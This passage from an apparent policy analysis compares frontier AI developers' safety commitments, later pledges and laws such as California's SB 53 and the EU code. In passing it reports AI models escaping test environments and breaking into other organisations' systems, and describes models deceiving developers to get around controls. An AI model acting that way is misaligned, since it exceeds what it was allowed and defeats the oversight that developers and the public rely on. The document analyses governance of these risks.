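OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or their delegate decides. A board committee can review that decision, but only the board can reverse it. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and will "potentially update" it, so leaving it unchanged for twenty months did not break the rule. The other three companies make looser promises. Google DeepMind will develop its framework as it identifies new risks, Meta committed to updating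 its first framework as the technology developed, and xAI wrote in its 2025 versions that it expected to review and adjust its framework continuously.

None of these promises favours stricter changes over looser ones, as the Paris Agreement's rule on progression does.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has firmer rules. OpenAI wrote it to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The company must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and must assess the document at least every twelve months. It must also write a plan to correct any failure to follow the European rules. The document covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. It contains no competitor clause.

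The second framework also covers harmful manipulation again, but OpenAI has set no risk levels for it and doubts that pre-release testing is the best way to address it. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but does not have to. OpenAI (2026) still regards the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so the document with the weaker amendment rules remains the main guide to its most serious decisions.

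### Models released before their safety reports

In 2025, critics accused Google, OpenAI and xAI of releasing models before publishing evidence that the models were safe. The table shows how long after release the first system card appeared.

| Model | Release | First system card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
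| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google promised in Seoul to report publicly, and it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new public releases. Yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying customers without a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. The first card was six pages and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published a fuller one on 28 April.

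In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to say who outside the company had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

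Google's report was late by any ordinary standard, but a breach of the Seoul commitments would be hard to prove. Undertaking I requires an assessment before deployment, and Google says it made one. Undertaking VII requires public reporting but sets no date, so a card published three weeks after release still counts. Involving a government institute before release is optional. The parliamentarians have the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model, and calling a product experimental does not make it less dangerous to the public. The text also lacks the definition and schedule they requested.

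OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, followed a similar pattern. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers on its most expensive plan and published the system card on the day it extended access to cheaper plans. It seems to have treated the wider launch as the one that required a system card. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings with each frontier release and cited deep research as a past example.

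GPT-4.1 had come out the day before that promise. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. This defence is stronger than Google's because the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and OpenAI already had reasoning models that were better at many difficult tasks. But GPT-4.1 was better at writing code than some of OpenAI's larger models, and the company itself decided which abilities counted. If the definition excludes GPT-4.1, the commitments did not require OpenAI to report on it.

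xAI had the weakest case. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public for releasing Grok 4 with no safety report at all. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI did not publish any results until it released the system card and the final framework together in August. On a literal reading, the February draft may not have applied to Grok 4, which could already have been in development. The Seoul commitments did apply, because xAI presented the model as the best in the world. Undertaking VII still contained no deadline, so only the missing framework was clearly a breach. The six-week silence was a failure of openness that the text does not measure.

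Lateness is easier to judge for nationally determined contributions (NDCs) than for AI safety commitments. Anyone could count the parties that missed the NDC deadline of 10 February 2025. With AI models, critics first have to argue about whether a release counts as deployment, whether the model is at the frontier and how much delay is acceptable.

OpenAI published system cards more promptly for its later models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the model's release and includes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The GPT-6.2 card also appeared on launch day.

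### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

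The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can be responsible for talking to an outside assessor and still share something with it that company policy forbids. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being too frank without seeing the policies and the messages. The Seoul text does not settle the question, because undertaking VIII commits a company only to explaining how outsiders are involved, if at all, and does not protect employees who speak to them.

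The case matters because an assessor depends heavily on what staff are willing to say. METR's work at Anthropic relied partly on interviews, and an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may answer more cautiously, even if the dismissals were justified. Britain's climate reviewers have less of this problem because they check figures that a government must produce under common rules.

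Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publishing results. Clear rules should make it safer for staff to speak, if the company applies them generously. METR's willingness to take part suggests it still expected to learn something useful. The arrangement gives outsiders far more access than the Seoul text requires, but it is a pilot that OpenAI created and can end.

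### Together or apart after February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back inadequately protected models. Over the next five months, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published new or revised frameworks, which cover more of the same dangers than their earlier ones did. OpenAI's legal framework and Meta's revised one both include loss of control, which xAI already covered, and OpenAI and Google both address manipulation again. One reason is that OpenAI and xAI wrote their latest documents partly to meet the same laws.

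OpenAI, Google and Meta, at least, also grew more alike in their reluctance to promise to stop if others did not. But the companies made no common change to their security or their rules for halting. Google raised its security standard in April, while OpenAI left the Preparedness Framework unchanged until Astra made parts of it obsolete.

The companies' conduct diverged further over the summer. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI delayed its most advanced training and release, while Anthropic maintained that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed and that its guardrails already prevented misaligned behaviour. Axios called this something of a role reversal, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic also delayed training months later, but each company acted under its own rules.

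OpenAI has since tried to make such rules common. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, the area in which Astra had become worse. OpenAI left open the exact limit and how developers would pass the check. It also described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage, so it evidently did not count on other companies to pause too.

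The four companies converged on which risks to write about but diverged on when to act. Their frameworks have become somewhat easier to compare, but each company still decides for itself when a danger is serious enough to delay a model.

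## The summits and pledges after Seoul

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments, 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, to help decide when a danger is serious enough to hold back a model. Such thresholds would have given companies a common limit and outsiders a common standard for judging all the frameworks.

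### The governments' thresholds

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on the level at which a risk becomes severe. According to the UK government, the signatories agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

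To turn a named ability into a threshold, governments would also have had to settle how much help counts as meaningful, who receives it and which test measures it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks differ on these points. The countries set themselves the "ambition" of developing proposals with companies, academics and civil society before the AI Action Summit, nine months later.

The summit produced no shared thresholds. In November 2026 the leaders of nine governments were still promising to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Only five of the 27 countries signed that promise: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. South Korea, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, did not sign, and neither did the United States, Germany or India.

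Government testers have kept working together through an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. This work is useful because a risk threshold is of little use without a reliable way to test whether a model has crossed it. But governments have not agreed on how much risk is too much, and better tests do not settle that question.

### The summits in France and India

The AI Action Summit opened on the day the companies' frameworks were due, which made it the obvious occasion to check them. About sixty countries signed the closing statement, which dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but did not list which companies had published a framework or assess what the frameworks contained.

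Britain, which had announced the Seoul commitments with South Korea, did not sign even that statement. It complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States did not sign either, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. Given the American position, a formal review of companies that are mostly American would have been hard to arrange. The hosts could still have published a list of the missing frameworks without anyone's consent.

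India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration had wider support but a broader and softer subject, the spread of AI's benefits, and it did not review the Seoul frameworks.

India also obtained new promises from companies, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. Leading foreign developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises are worthwhile, and the second is somewhat relevant to safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But neither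 covers thresholds or what a company should do when its model crosses one.

Neither of the two summits after Seoul produced a collective assessment of the companies' promises, and the second produced a new set of promises on a different subject.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent to a stocktake is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. In 2024 the UK government said the report was meant to give policymakers a shared, science-based understanding of the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The 2026 edition came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than a hundred experts contributed to it, and more than thirty countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

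The 2026 edition counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It explains how the frameworks link a model's abilities to safeguards, and describes how they differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds they set. It also notes that most risk management is still voluntary and that evidence on how well the measures work in practice is limited. The interim update found that implementation was mixed.

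In some ways the report suits AI better than a copy of the climate stocktake would. It appears about once a year, with shorter updates in between, while the stocktake takes place every five years. The experts write the report themselves, so a government that dislikes a finding cannot negotiate its removal. They may also discuss individual companies, whereas the stocktake may not single out countries.

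The International AI Safety Report summarises research and does not judge whether all the frameworks together keep global risk below an agreed level, because no such level exists. It also relies largely on what companies publish. It lacks the political part of a stocktake, in which governments have to respond to the findings. If the report describes a company's type of threshold as weak, the company does not have to reply, and the report makes no policy recommendations for it to follow.

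The Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, is separate from the Seoul commitments and gives AI companies a common reporting format. Companies can answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers. This resembles the climate transparency rules more closely than anything in the Seoul text does, but taking part is voluntary and the answers are the companies' own accounts.

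### China's industry commitments

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a domestic text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts and concluded that the Chinese one was probably modelled on the Seoul commitments.

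Under both texts, companies promise to red-team their own models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to put people in charge of safety. The Chinese companies promised more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and on precautions for open-source models, where several of them are strong competitors. They promised less on red lines, which are central to the Seoul text. Singer suggested that Beijing might have seen such limits as too restrictive when it wanted to signal support for AI.

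The commitments call for transparency towards the government and the public. They also have a stronger sponsor than the Seoul text. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort, and a think tank under the same ministry announced the commitments. The alliance's proposals from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has reason to treat a voluntary promise as a draft of a future rule, even if nobody publishes a score for its compliance.

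Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the AI Action Summit and publish frameworks alongside Western ones. MiniMax and 01.AI signed around that time, but neither had published a framework by the end of 2025. The domestic text reached many more Chinese developers than the Seoul commitments did, but it left out most of what made those commitments distinctive.

### The White House accord

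On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six companies had joined the Seoul commitments, Nvidia only after the summit, and each had published a framework. Microsoft and Amazon had also done both but did not sign.

The text is short: two pages, one of them for signatures. It opens from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that follow:

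- controls that monitor a model's abilities and goals during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

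The concern about hacking was based on recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

Two of these layers are stronger than the equivalent parts of the Seoul text. In Seoul, companies promised to assess risks during training only "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders were involved "if at all". Under the accord, monitoring covers training as well as deployment, and every company needs an outside auditor. Companies have long invited hackers to attack individual models and find their flaws, but an auditor should be able to tell whether the company would have noticed those flaws without the hackers.

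The accord is weaker on publication. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a quarter of its models' attempts to reach the internet, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which should make sure the company repairs the monitoring. None of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public, whereas the UNFCCC publishes what its reviewers find. The layers also do not include setting a threshold or holding back a model that crosses one, and they do not mention Seoul.

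Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the accord relies on outside auditors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported no means of enforcing it and described it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was only a start. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

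Opinion outside the companies was divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

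### A task force with dates

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord has a body responsible for following up. The White House set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on dates for commitments that previously had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

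| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

These promises are easy to check, since a company will either have hired an auditor by December 31 or not. They are less useful for judging whether a model is safe, because they set no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditors will also start work a month before the companies must finish the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. That could be an advantage if the auditors help write the standards, but a company could also choose standards it already meets.

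The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the "key areas" the controls must cover are not yet fully defined. Until the task force defines them, auditors at Meta and OpenAI could both report that the controls work and mean different things. LaCasse noted in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is also unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

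### The November declaration

Six weeks after the White House accord, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together to sign another text. Government.nl published it in full as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is unrelated to the Paris climate treaty.

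The Dutch government lists nine heads of state or government and nine companies as signatories on 9 November. Five of the companies had signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are not on the list. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reported a Canadian list that leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four non-profits, including SaferAI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference.

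This declaration names the Seoul commitments and several other efforts as groundwork for cooperation, and it addresses two of the main gaps in the commitments. The signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format that allows comparison. They would put such material in a shared public repository. If they do this, AI will have the beginnings of transparency rules.

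Developers also promise to have ways to shut down a model, including during training and internal use. This would have been relevant to the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. But the declaration does not specify when a company should shut a model down, whereas the Seoul text at least ties stopping to a threshold. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices.

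One passage recognises the importance of reporting lines that protect researchers inside companies. OpenAI signed the text a month after announcing that it had dismissed three safety researchers. Governments promised more than companies did, committing to offer confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines, schedules no next meeting and names no body to run the common framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks enforcement power.

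### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, to discuss whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, ran confidential talks over the following weeks. It published ten principles on 4 December, at a reception in Buckingham Palace.

Participants came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Some news reports call these companies signatories, but the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, according to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026). Without such a list, it is hard to hold a particular company to the principles.

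The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", for human control and accountability, and for "prudence at the frontier". They also cover work, education, the environment and a fair distribution of benefits. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), under the principles people should keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

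Ditchley presented the principles as values against which people might judge their choices, not as a system of regulation. Its announcement does not mention reporting, review or the Seoul commitments. A company could comply with "prudence at the frontier" in almost any way it liked, and nobody could show that it had not complied. The Seoul commitments, made two and a half years earlier, were much more demanding.

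### Rising standards, or fresh starts

| Pledge | Companies | Reporting and review | Link to Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, December 2024 | 17 | Openness to government and public; ministry-guided alliance | Similar wording |
| White House, September 2026 | 6 | Outside auditor reports to a board committee; task force sets dates | None in the four steps |
| November declaration, 2026 | 9 on the Dutch list | Findings in a standard format, with no date | Named as groundwork |
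| Dumfries House, December 2026 | No list of signatories | None announced | None announced |

On a hopeful reading, each pledge adds something the earlier ones lacked. China's commitments covered developers that had stayed out of the Seoul process. The White House accord made outside audits a standard expectation and, after two months, gave companies dates. The November declaration added a promise of comparable reports. Voluntary promises have also become rules before in China, and the American accord mentions that possibility.

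Companies had new things to promise because they had learned from experience, which supports the case for replacing the Seoul text. In May 2024, few people worried about a model breaking out of its own safety test, so a text written then and never replaced would have missed that danger.

The less hopeful reading is that signing a new pledge lets everyone avoid asking about the old one. Five of the six companies in the White House accord had made commitments to a previous administration in 2023, including one to let outsiders test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that companies intended those commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Only Wang and colleagues, who were academics, systematically checked how companies had kept them. A government that wanted to raise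 the standard could have started from their finding that most companies had published nothing about how they protect model weights.

Mistral is the clearest example. As of June 2026 it still had no safety framework. In November it signed a declaration, also signed by the French president, about building a common framework on "existing frameworks". Nobody required Mistral to produce its overdue framework before signing, though the hosts would have lost nothing by doing so and it might have worked where watchdogs' lists had failed.

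Paris pledges are also replaced, but each new NDC comes from the same country, covers the same subject and goes into the same registry as the old one, so anyone can compare the two. The AI pledges change host, subject and membership each time. Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in both the Seoul commitments and all three of the 2026 texts from Washington, France and Britain. IBM, Naver and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments but neither the White House accord nor the November declaration, so a new standard in either text does not update their pledges.

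The pledges have not grown stronger in every area either. Later pledges are firmer on who checks a company's safeguards, but none of the four repeats the promise in undertaking IV to hold back a model that a company cannot make safe enough. Anthropic retreated from that promise in February 2026.

So far, the second reading fits the Seoul commitments better, because no summit or later pledge has reviewed them. The first may still prove right about outside audits. A good test will be whether the White House task force publishes, in February 2027, which of the six companies met its dates.

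After the November meeting in France, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office named the planned text the "Manchester Compact" and said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

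The G20 has an advantage over the November group because its members include the United States, China and the home governments of eighteen of the twenty Seoul signatories, all except the two from the United Arab Emirates. But it works by consensus, which tends to favour the softest wording. Britain could usefully publish a review of how well companies have kept the commitments it announced in 2024 before it asks them for new ones, and it needs no one else's agreement to do so.

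## Laws that make companies publish and follow their own frameworks

A company that ignores its Seoul commitments faces only criticism. Since January 2026, large AI developers covered by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) have faced fines if they fail to publish a safety framework or to follow it. Brookings, an American think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into accountability that a government can enforce.

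New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union has a code of practice backed by its AI Act. All of them let companies write most of their own promises, much as the Paris Agreement sets binding procedures but lets each country choose its own targets.

### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

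Engineers often estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion fragments, would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. Later rounds of training count towards the total.

Unlike the Seoul definition of frontier AI, this limit does not change when a rival releases a better model. It will still become outdated as algorithms improve, so California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

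A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards. A company could probably satisfy the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it seldom uses any.

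SB 53 is stricter than the Paris Agreement in one respect, because a company must follow its own framework, while a country does not have to reach its target. That gives companies a reason to promise less, or to divide their promises between two documents. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate framework for legal purposes, and both could argue that only this document binds them. However, SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to include any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and it separately bans materially false statements about how a company manages that risk.

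### Changing a framework, and reporting under it

A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It is allowed to weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The company in the earlier example raised its threshold in April, after a model had crossed it, and released the model the same day. SB 53 would let it publish its reasons in May, when customers were already using the model, and would not require the reasons to be good. If the company had released the model first and changed the framework a week later, it would have broken the law. The Seoul text is better on this point, at least on paper, because undertaking IV includes a duty to hold back an unsafe model and SB 53 does not.

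The law is much better than the Seoul text on the timing of reports. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the day it deploys a new frontier model. If this rule had applied in 2025, Google could not have waited 22 days to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless it had shown that it released the model to customers mainly for evaluation. A company that redacts a report must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. But the reports have no common format or tests, so readers still cannot easily compare companies.

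Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers:

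- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

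From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on these incidents with the companies' names removed. This is the law's closest equivalent to the Paris stocktake, but it covers only incidents and does not assess whether the frameworks together are strict enough.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

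Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who notices a falsified test but does not work on risk must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new section also omits outside evaluators from the list of people to whom an employee may report. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October might well count as covered employees, but the section would not clearly protect conversations with METR.

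The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), found that the legislature had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

### An early dispute over OpenAI's framework

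The Midas Project tested the new law within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cyberattacks. The framework calls for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour at that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

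OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, so it should not get the benefit of the doubt too easily. But if companies lose disputes over ambiguous wording, they may write vaguer frameworks, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of precision. The Midas Project also could not take its reading of the text to court under SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. A company may therefore weaken its framework under the New York law too, if it publishes the change and its reasons.

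New York is stricter about incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours, and about repeat offenders, which it can fine up to $3 million. It also assigns oversight to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports and can write more detailed rules, which could eventually include a common format.

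Narayan (2026) pointed out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Without such a system, officials in California and New York may each have only part of the evidence about the same model.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it has no revenue test. The Act requires the developer to assess and reduce those risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose safety chapter explains what a framework should contain.

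Under the code, a company should define risk tiers for each systemic risk in terms of a model's abilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. "Dangerously capable in biology" would not qualify, but a tier based on how many steps of a laboratory procedure novices complete with the model's help probably would, since testers could measure it. The code also allows other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk.

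A company that has signed the code may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. This rule is the closest match to undertaking IV in any of the three texts. Anthropic has signed the code, but its 2026 policy says it might continue despite a high level of risk to the world. That is hard to reconcile with the code unless Anthropic can show that the risk from its own model is acceptable.

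Companies can revise their frameworks, but must explain each change and send the new version to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. The framework must also remain at least "state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a safeguard its competitors still used would struggle to meet that standard. If all of them dropped it, the standard would presumably fall too, so the rule only partly prevents companies from weakening their frameworks.

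Before selling a model, the company sends the AI Office a report whose contents the code lists in detail. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing it helps assess or reduce the risks. The code normally requires outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The AI Office can request documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It has had its enforcement powers for only four months, since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

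| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, but it must stay state of the art |
| Common format | Required subjects only | Required subjects; office may add rules | Detailed contents, mostly confidential |
| Who checks | No routine check | New state office | Outside evaluators and the AI Office |
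| Assessment of all companies | Anonymous incident report | Annual report | AI Office monitors whether the code is working |
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The European system has the most complete set of mechanisms, and the AI Office, unlike the Paris reviewers, can reject a participant's own view of what is acceptable. But there is no agreed limit on the combined risk from all developers, so the AI Office cannot use its monitoring to assess their collective progress against a shared goal, as the global stocktake does for countries under the Paris Agreement.

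### Seoul signatories outside the laws

The middle column below is an estimate because SB 53 does not list the companies it covers and developers do not always disclose how much computation they use. The last column uses the European Commission's list from August 2025.

| Seoul signatories | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Almost certainly covered | Signed |
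| xAI | Almost certainly covered | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Almost certainly covered | Refused to sign |
| Amazon, IBM, Microsoft | Depends on the size of their models | Signed |
| Naver, Nvidia, Samsung | Depends on the size of their models | Did not sign |
| Cohere, Mistral | Probably too little revenue | Signed |
| 01.AI, G42, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Probably below at least one limit | Did not sign |

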